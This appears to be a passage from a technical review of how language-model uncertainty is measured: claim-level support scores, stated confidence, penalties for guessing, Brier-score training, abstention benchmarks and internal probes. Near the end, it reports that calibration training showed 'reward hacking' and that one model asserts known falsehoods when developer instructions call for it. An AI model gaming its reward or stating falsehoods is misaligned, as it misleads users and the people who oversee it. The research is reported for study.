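Another approach scores each claim using the probabilities of its tokens, which takes less computation because it needs no extra answers. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026), for example, applies the idea behind kernel language entropy to individual tokens and combines the results into a score for each claim. In the paper's example, this method flags only an incorrect price of $1,699, while an older token-based method also flags several correct claims.

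### Asking the questions that a claim answers

A second answer to the same prompt may not mention the claim being checked. Farquhar and colleagues identified this problem when they considered regenerating each sentence of a biography. One version of a sentence might describe the person's family and another their profession, so the text would vary even if the model could reliably give both facts.

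The researchers instead asked questions about each claim. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. It then split the biographies into 150 claims, and the researchers found 45 of them to be wrong. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. For each question, the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions. If more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", they set the uncertainty to its maximum.

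For the bolt answer, the model might be asked which clause covers the fatigue check, with the number it gave before hidden. It would then have to name a clause or answer "I don't know."

The method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also beat a version of P(True), in which the model sees the new answers before judging the claim. However, P(True) was slightly better at choosing which claims to keep once the 20% with the worst scores had been removed. Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of error is writing the questions, since some questions miss the point of the claim. The procedure takes 20 requests per claim, two to write the questions and 18 to answer them.

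### Interrogating the model about its own claims

A model generates each sentence from the text before it, so an early mistake can lead to a coherent but false story. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 70B described him as an Irish architect and invented a firm, a tower and two awards to match. All eleven claims in the biography were wrong, yet three of the five sampled biographies supported the claim that he was an architect. When the researchers asked for his profession in a separate session, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

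Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, combines both kinds of evidence. It measures the support for each claim as the share of sampled answers that entail it. It also has the model ask up to three questions about the claim and answer each several times without seeing the biography. The model then estimates how far the answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The claim's "faithfulness", $F$, is one minus the average contradiction. For the claim that Byrne was an architect, the model rated the contradictions at 0.5, 1 and 1, so the faithfulness was 0.17.

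A low score also counts against the claims that follow. Claim $c_i$ receives the weight

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i}\bigl(1-F(c_j)\bigr)e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the effect of an earlier claim fades. The paper's formula for uncertainty multiplies this weight by the support. That must be a misprint or an omission, because it would make a claim more uncertain when more answers agree with it, which contradicts the paper's own explanation of the Byrne example.

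Fan and colleagues tested the method on six models, using 50 biographies and 50 other topics. The AUROC values, averaged over the models, were:

| Method | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Support alone | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Support with questions (IUQ) | 0.864 | 0.740 |
| Best score from token probabilities of the original answer | 0.651 | 0.552 |

To test whether early mistakes explained the improvement, the researchers also checked the new answers against the claims that came after the one in question. This version averaged about 0.846 on the biographies and retained roughly 40% of the gain over support alone, which suggests that part of the benefit comes simply from asking more questions.

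The method used about 47% more tokens than an earlier one based on support alone. It also relies on the same model to split the text, write the questions, answer them and judge the contradictions. If the model had also called Byrne an architect in every separate session, its answers would have made the false claim seem better supported.

### Which choices worked best

Each of these papers compares its own method with a few others. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tests many combinations of three choices under the same conditions: whether to split an answer into sentences or claims, how to score each part, and how to combine the scores into one for the whole answer.

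They used five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Llama 4 Maverick. The prompts asked for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote one answer to be scored and ten more for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each scoring method, averaged over the five models.

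| Unit and scoring method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: support from the other answers | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claim: position in a network of claims and answers | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claim: agreement between answers to a question | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Sentence: support from the other answers | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sentence: support from the closest sentence in each answer | 0.64 | 0.62 |
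| Sentence: agreement between answers to questions | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The network method links each claim to every answer that entails it and gives higher scores to more central claims. It needs the claims from all the sampled answers, yet it never beat simple support by more than 0.01, so Bouchard and colleagues recommend simple support. They found five extra answers were usually enough, since further ones typically added less than 0.01.

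Claims did better than sentences, though the two tasks differ. The grader accepted 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies but 46% of the sentences, because a single error can make a long sentence wrong.

The poor result for questions may differ from the biography experiment by Farquhar and colleagues because that experiment used larger claims and asked six questions about each, while Bouchard and colleagues asked only one question about each small claim. In their example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor", asking for her profession has several correct answers because she is also a comedian and a writer, while asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away. The IUQ results suggest that questions work better as a supplement to support than as a replacement for it.

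A simple average of the claim scores worked best overall for scoring a whole answer. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. Bouchard and colleagues still consider the lowest score useful in high-risk work, where one wrong claim can matter more than the average.

None of this makes the scores into probabilities. In the biographies, the support scores had an expected calibration error of 0.10 to 0.15.

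### The bolt answer, claim by claim

Suppose the engineer has the model answer the bolt question ten more times and checks four claims from the original answer. The fourth is an extra remark that rolled threads resist fatigue better than cut ones, which is true. The counts below are invented.

| Claim | Support | Contradict | Don't mention it | Share that support it | Share ignoring silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
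| High preload reduces the changing load on the bolt | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Class 10.9 has a nominal tensile strength of 1,000 megapascals | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Rolled threads resist fatigue better | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The fatigue check is in the cited clause | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.29 |

Bouchard and colleagues recommend a simple score, the share of answers that support each claim. It correctly shows that the clause needs checking, but it raises the same doubt about the rolled threads. Counting only the answers that mention a claim distinguishes the two cases.

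### How large a claim should be

Claims vary in size from one study to the next. The biographies that Zhang and colleagues used had roughly one fact for every five words, while those of Farquhar and colleagues had about one claim for every ten words. *AGSC* (2026) proposes adapting the size of the units to the text. The Katherine Ryan example suggests that the right size also depends on the scoring method, because a small claim is easy to check against another answer but hard to turn into a good question.

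Scores based on different units therefore can't be compared. Splitting the statement about preload into three smaller claims would also raise its weight in the average from a quarter to a half without changing the advice.

Splitting can introduce errors too. Two researchers on Bouchard's team checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. They found one that misrepresented the original answer, 13 that couldn't be understood without the surrounding text, and three facts the model had left out. Farquhar and colleagues accepted every split in their biographies. These error rates are low, but they come from descriptive texts, where most facts can be understood on their own. Engineering advice is often conditional. "Use a 12-millimetre bolt" may be right for one load and dangerous for another, so a claim that loses its condition can't be judged.

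Scoring claims separately can also miss errors that arise only when the claims are combined. An answer might recommend lubricating a bolt's thread and give a tightening torque suitable for a dry one. Each instruction could be sound on its own, but following both would overtighten the bolt, because lubrication reduces friction.

Smaller units make grading more reliable. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat some of Gemini's checks, the two models agreed on 89–92% of claims but only 82–85% of sentences. Agreement can be much lower when two checkers are used to check whether a text supports a claim. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compares two checkers that were 76% and 77% accurate. On five of 14 datasets, both checkers flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one flagged as unsupported. An engineer who switched checkers could therefore get a different list of claims to look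 up, even if the new checker were just as accurate.

### True details that few answers mention

A true detail, like the remark about rolled threads, can score badly because most answers leave it out. In the CLUE example about Apple, Wayne's sale of his stake was scored as the most uncertain concept, although he did sell it less than two weeks after the company was founded. Support depends partly on which details the prompt leads the model to mention.

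Ignoring silence would raise the scores of such details, but it would also raise the scores of invented ones. If one of the ten extra answers repeated a made-up test report and the other nine didn't mention it, the report would get a score of 1. Bouchard and colleagues tested a milder version of this idea, LUQ's formula, which keeps silent answers in the average but drops the neutral category from their scores. Simple support, which counts silence against a claim, did better with all five models on both datasets. Its average AUROC was about 0.03 higher on the biographies and 0.02 higher on the other topics. In these tests, then, claims that other answers left out were wrong often enough for silence to be useful evidence.

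When a system removes low-scoring claims and has a model rewrite the answer from the rest, it can also discard many true claims. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the lowest-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, the 50 kept would include about 45 correct and 5 wrong ones, while the 50 removed would include about 27 correct and 23 wrong ones, so just over half of the removed claims would be true. Other researchers have proposed choosing the cut-off so that the remaining claims meet a statistical guarantee, but this still discards the true claims that fall below it.

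For this reason, flagging doubtful claims may be better than deleting them. Bouchard and colleagues warn that deletion hides the model's uncertainty and makes an answer look more certain, so their software also reports the original answer and the score of every claim. In the bolt example, deleting the clause number would remove the engineer's only pointer to the fatigue check, whereas flagging it would prompt the engineer to look it up.

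Direct questions could also help with claims that most answers don't mention. The model would probably give the same answer each time it was asked whether rolled or cut threads resist fatigue better, while its answers about the clause number would still vary. The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues would need 20 requests per claim, or 80 for the four claims in the bolt answer. Checking only the claims about the rolled threads and the clause would reduce the total to 40. Neither Bouchard and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tested such selective questioning.

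## The view that a model can report its own confidence

Questioning a model repeatedly about two claims in the bolt answer takes 40 requests. Asking it to state a probability for each claim takes one, and this works even with models that return no token probabilities. Wagner and Abend recommended stated probabilities over token probabilities. But a model generates a stated probability in the same way as the rest of its answer, so "90% confident" could be as much of a guess as the clause number beside it. The case for using stated probabilities depends on experiments that compare them with results, and on training that rewards accurate ones.

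### Judging an answer after giving it

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) made an early case for self-assessment using Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all their tests used models that had been trained only to continue text, not yet to act as assistants. The largest of these were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options by letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse, which suggests that the models were better at comparing options than at judging one on its own.

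To test that second ability on open questions, the researchers had a model answer a question, then used a new prompt to have it classify its answer as true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to the option "true". It is a token probability, but with only two options, it isn't split among different wordings of the same response, as the probability of an open answer is.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Calibration became reasonable when the prompt included 20 worked examples, although these did less to improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, and added some of the information that agreement among answers provides. Showing these samples helped more with short answers than with computer programs or worked solutions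 to mathematics problems.

When the 52-billion-parameter model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 50%, that answer was much more likely to be right than its answers in general. This difference grew with model size, so larger models were better at judging their own answers, relative to how well they answered. But answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model did the judging. As a model improves, the mistakes it has to detect also become more plausible.

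### Predicting whether the model can answer

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before generating any answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". They added an output to the model for this estimate and trained it on trivia questions that the model had already answered 30 times each. If 20 answers were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The ideal P(IK) for that question was therefore 67%, the model's expected accuracy on it.

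On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864, but its calibration was often poor on other kinds of task. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a source that addressed the question, although the training examples had no such sources.

It is less clear whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is for models in general. One test compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) contained some information specific to the model, but general difficulty could still account for much of the score.

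A high P(IK) doesn't always indicate knowledge either. The AI researcher Owain Evans suggested the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. About three quarters of those numbers are composite, so a model that picks one at random will usually be right.

### Asking for a percentage

By 2023, the most widely used models were assistants trained on human ratings of their answers. This training tends to concentrate probability on the preferred response, which makes token probabilities overconfident. In a brief test of one such model, Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the overconfidence by raising the temperature to 2.5. But many providers didn't release token probabilities.

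*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat write their confidence as a number. The test used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. The baseline was agreement between ten sampled answers. The table gives the expected calibration error.

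| Model and method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: agreement between ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT: one guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT: four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4: agreement between ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4: one guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
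| GPT-4: four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated probabilities often halved the error, but on SciQ nearly all of the gain came from asking for four guesses and keeping the one with the highest probability. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Stated probabilities did not help every model; with a single guess, Claude 1's error on SciQ rose from 0.216 to 0.265.

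The improvement was mostly in calibration. For ChatGPT on SciQ, asking for four guesses only slightly raised a measure of how well the scores ranked the answers, from 0.752 to 0.763. Having the model reason step by step before answering didn't improve calibration.

The researchers also let the models choose from a list of phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". They first converted these into probabilities using a survey of 123 people, which gave ChatGPT an error of 0.166 on SciQ. When they instead based each phrase's probability on how often the model was right when using it on a calibration set, the error fell to 0.064. The model's choice of phrase was informative about whether it was correct, but it used the phrases differently from how people do.

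These assistants are now several generations old, and Del and colleagues' tests of stated confidence in newer reasoning models did not measure calibration.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

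Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model can't work out birthdays from a pattern, so it has to learn each one separately. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share that appear only once in the training data. If that share is 20%, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The clause number in the bolt answer is a similar kind of fact.

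Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so guessing never has a lower expected score than declining. In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing an invented fact.

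Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 30, one model declines to answer, and the second guesses and gets six right. If the score counts only correct answers, the guessing model wins 76 to 70, despite its 24 wrong answers. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by this score will keep the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold $t$ to the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

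$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives

$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$$

so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is $0.9/0.1$, or nine points. The next table applies it to the probabilities assumed earlier for the three claims in the bolt answer, and to a claim exactly at the threshold.

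| Claim | Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, nine-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preload principle | 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Tensile strength | 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| A claim at the threshold | 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Clause number | 30% | 0.30 | −6.00 |

Under this rule, the model should give the first two claims and leave out the clause number. The model that guessed on 30 questions would score 76 − 216 = −140, while the one that declined them would still score 70.

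Others had already proposed penalties for errors, and some school examinations have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold and that the main benchmarks should adopt it, since a separate test for hallucinations has little effect if every leading benchmark rewards guessing. When the penalty is stated, a single model can adapt and do best at every threshold, whereas with an unstated penalty, a model that answers only when confident and one that guesses more freely will each win on some tests.

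The algebra shows what an ideal test-taker should do, but not that new benchmarks would change how companies train their models. It also assumes that the model can tell a claim that is 95% likely to be correct from one that is 30% likely. A penalty for wrong answers encourages the model to use these likelihoods but can't provide them.

### Rewarding honest percentages

A model that only answers or declines applies one threshold for everyone. If a model states its confidence as a percentage, an engineer can demand 99% for advice about preload and accept 60% for a clause number that is easy to look up. Training a model to give such percentages requires a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

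The Brier score is one, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is zero only when $q = p$, and the second does not depend on the number the model states. If the clause number has a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30%, 0.57 for stating 90%, and 0.30 for stating 0%.

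Squaring the error is essential here. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between confidence and outcome, the model would do best by stating 0% for the clause number and 100% for any claim more likely to be true than false.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earned the highest rewards. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their reward is

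$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

By the previous result, the expected score is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. Honest reporting ($q = p$) still maximizes the score, giving $p^2$. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

That second property doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. Suppose the reward replaced the Brier penalty with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would then earn −0.31 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, so the model would gain by giving an answer it could be sure was wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scores such as the Brier score can avoid this problem.

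The Brier reward is an average of rescaled threshold scores. Multiplying the threshold scores by $2(1-t)$ doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining, but a correct answer now scores $2(1-t)$ and a wrong one scores $-2t$. Suppose the model states a confidence $q$ and answers at every threshold below it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its reward is $2q - q^2$ if it is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong, which is the reward $R$. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of averaging to turn a reward for abstaining at the right time into a reward for stating the right confidence.

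### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares four sources of confidence on new questions of the same kind. The first three use a model trained only to give correct answers.

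| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Second model trained to predict correctness | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Stated, after training with the Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

After ordinary training, the stated confidence was useless. The calibration error of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, which is what a model would get by always claiming to be certain. The Brier reward corrected this and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

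Average token probability ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than the trained reports did, although its values were far too high. If the provider releases token probabilities, someone with a calibration set might therefore get a comparable score by rescaling the average. The trained reports ranked answers better on six other datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60, but their calibration error there was 0.21, much worse than on HotpotQA.

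The result was similar in mathematics, where calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model first on 500 solutions with written analyses of their uncertainty. This gave the best calibration but sharply reduced accuracy on other subjects.

Fine-tuning on graded answers can also train calibration, without reinforcement learning. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that about a thousand graded answers were enough to outperform prompting methods. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to a model's verbal confidence statements. For each possible confidence value, it multiplies the squared error by the probability that the model would state that value, then adds up the results. The model minimises this total by always stating the available value closest to its true chance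 of being right.

Later work has changed the reward in other ways. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while still reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards in which the bonus for a correct answer can depend on the stated confidence. It reports "reward hacking" on practical datasets, where models raised their reward without doing what the designers intended. A proof that honesty earns the highest reward does not guarantee that training will produce honest reports.

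### When stated confidence carries little information

Models without this training can report confidence that barely changes with their accuracy. In a 2026 experiment, researchers had Qwen 2.5 7B make predictions from structured clinical data. Accuracy was 49% with a basic prompt and 75% after they added worked examples and evidence about which patient details mattered. The stated confidence stayed between 0.86 and 0.94 throughout, varying slightly with the format of the prompt rather than the quality of the predictions. Rescaling can do little to improve a score that is nearly constant. The experiment tested a small model on a specialised task, so it doesn't show that larger models fail in the same way.

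Words such as "probably" might be a more natural way for a model to express doubt. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) allowed for the possibility that a model uses such words consistently but differently from people. If a given model always used "perhaps" at the same level of confidence, a user could learn what it meant.

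Researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets, and told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence. For each sentence, they sampled more answers and measured the share that didn't contradict it. They then averaged these shares over all the sentences containing a given hedge to get that hedge's value for each model and dataset.

The researchers then used these values to predict the agreement behind new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on the dataset that supplied the values and by 0.26 on other datasets. What "likely" indicates in GPT-5's answers to trivia questions would therefore be a poor guide for an engineer reading its advice about bolts.

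Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on this test, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. However, its hedges all had similar values within each dataset, which makes the values easy to transfer but gives the reader little reason to trust a "probably" more than a "perhaps".

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between sentences with a hedge and those without one. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

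The study compares hedges with how much a model's samples agree, not with whether its claims are correct. If a model hedged a wrong claim that it repeated in every sample, this test would count the hedge as a mistake, even though it would usefully warn an engineer that the claim might be wrong.

### Abstention in the models of late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, tests whether models decline questions they can't answer. Its factual questions cover business, law, health, software, the humanities, and science and engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a declined question scores zero. This is the threshold penalty with $t = 0.5$, since a wrong answer loses one point.

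Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67 at its highest effort setting. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. With the nine-point penalty for $t = 0.9$, the same answers would score about 79 − 108 = −29, which is worse than declining every question. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the instructions set a 90% threshold, but these figures can't show whether it would decline the right questions.

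The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The rate is roughly 57% for Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

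Net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. On a later leaderboard that still used the original questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and declined or partly answered about 9%. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers on the revised set as Fable 5.1 had on the original. It still declined or partly answered about 9% of the questions, so most of the improvement came from knowing more answers.

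Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than the older Mythos 5 when it has to answer from memory. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knows to be false when a developer's instructions call for it and the harm seems low. An application's hidden instructions could therefore affect how confident an answer sounds.

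The benchmark shows when a model answers and when it declines, but it doesn't test whether the model's stated confidence is calibrated, because it doesn't score stated percentages.

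## The view that a model's internal activity shows what it knows

Percentages, refusals and repeated answers are all text, and a network may compute uncertainty that its text doesn't show. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics question given to a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model's sampled answers all give the same wrong result, so semantic entropy is low, yet its internal state lies close to a direction that marks uncertainty. On this view, researchers should measure uncertainty inside the network, before the model produces text.

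A language model passes each token through a series of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, represents the token and information from the text before it. Each layer adds its results to the list, and the model computes the probabilities of the next token from the final version. This last step loses some information. For example, doubling every number in the final hidden state leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the model rescales the list first. Two different hidden states can therefore lead to identical text. Only experiments can show whether the difference between them is related to the model's uncertainty.

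### How to build a probe

The usual tool for reading a hidden state is a probe. Building one takes four steps.

1. **Collect.** Run the model on questions with known answers. Save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and label each answer right or wrong.
2. **Fit.** Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. The language model itself stays fixed.
3. **Select.** Compare layers on a separate set of questions and keep the one that works best.
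4. **Test.** Measure the probe's performance on new questions, preferably about topics that it did not see in training.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the standard linear probe in this form:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^{\top}u), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $u$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights learned in training, and $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds the results. A total of 2 gives a probability of 88%, a total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of −2 gives 12%.

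A probe that reads the hidden state before the model starts its answer can estimate only how likely the model is to answer correctly, as P(IK) does. A probe that reads it after the model has finished can also use the content of that answer.

Testing a probe on new topics matters because it can learn shortcuts. If an engineer trains one on checked answers about bolts, in which most clause numbers are wrong and most material strengths are right, the probe could score well just by detecting clause numbers. It would then flag a correct clause number as readily as an invented one, and it might fail completely on a subject where the model usually gets clause numbers right.

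Probes can also score separate parts of a long answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), researchers labelled entities such as names as supported or invented, and gave each token the label of its entity. Their linear probes flagged invented entities as the model generated them, with almost no extra computation. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes achieved an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did much worse on long ones.

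Farquhar and colleagues had found the opposite ranking for short answers. But their probe read only the final hidden state, and the models and labels also differed, so the two results don't settle which method is better in general.

### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Labels are much harder to get for ordinary prose than for quiz questions. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) wanted to separate knowledge gaps from inherent uncertainty in any text, one token at a time. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", the next word is almost certainly "Sweden", so a model that is unsure of it lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many words could follow, and more training would not narrow them to one. Nobody has the true probabilities for such sentences, so the researchers used a larger model's predictions instead.

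They started with tokens on which a small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four to eight equally likely tokens. If a larger model's entropy at the same point was close to zero, they counted the small model's uncertainty as a knowledge gap. If the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they counted the uncertainty as inherent. They then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish the two cases using only the small model's hidden state.

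The test included several precautions against shortcuts. The two models' entropies tend to rise and fall together, so the narrow band kept the probe from reading off the small model's entropy. The researchers also balanced how often each preceding token appeared in the two classes, because any model tends to be uncertain after a full stop. For the LLaMA models, they used Wikipedia articles created after the training cutoff, which the larger model could not have memorised.

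The table gives the AUROC for three pairs of models. All the probes learned from Wikipedia text only.

| Test | LLaMA 7B and 30B | LLaMA 7B and 65B | Pythia 1.4B and 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Probe on Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Probe on computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Probe on European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
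| Small model's entropy on Wikipedia | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The probes lost some accuracy on other kinds of text but stayed well above chance. A probe that had learned only patterns in encyclopedia writing would be unlikely to work on computer code, so the small models probably represent something more general about their uncertainty.

These figures come from an easy version of the task, which leaves out tokens on which the larger model was moderately sure. A working system would have to handle those tokens too. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

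They also tried a method that needs no training and uses a larger model only to check the results. It gives the small model a hint in an input made up of the prompt, one candidate for the next token, a document separator, and the prompt again. A model that lacks a fact should adopt the hint and become more certain. If many words would fit, the hint should make little difference, because a new document could easily continue in another way. The method tries each of the leading candidates and takes the lowest resulting entropy as the score.

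The method worked in a small model trained on artificial questions, some with a fixed answer and others with an answer drawn at random each time. The model copied hints only for questions with a fixed answer. On real text, the method was weaker than the probes. Its AUROC with LLaMA 7B was 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone, and fell to 0.56 without the marker between documents. It did no better than entropy alone with the Pythia models.

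The method assumes that a fact is knowable if the larger model is confident about it. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model has knowledge gaps too. If neither model has learned the clause number in the bolt answer, both will be uncertain, and the method will label the uncertainty as inherent even though only one number is right. If the larger model is confident and wrong, the method will still count the token as knowable, because it does not check the answer. The boundary between knowable and inherent also depends on which model is used as the reference. The LLaMA models date from 2023, and a current model would probably be confident about many tokens that they were uncertain about.

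The experiment also leaves out every token on which the small model was confident, so it provides no evidence about whether a probe can detect confident errors.

### Features for known and unknown names

A probe can find only the properties labelled in its training data, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them are active only on one recognisable kind of text.

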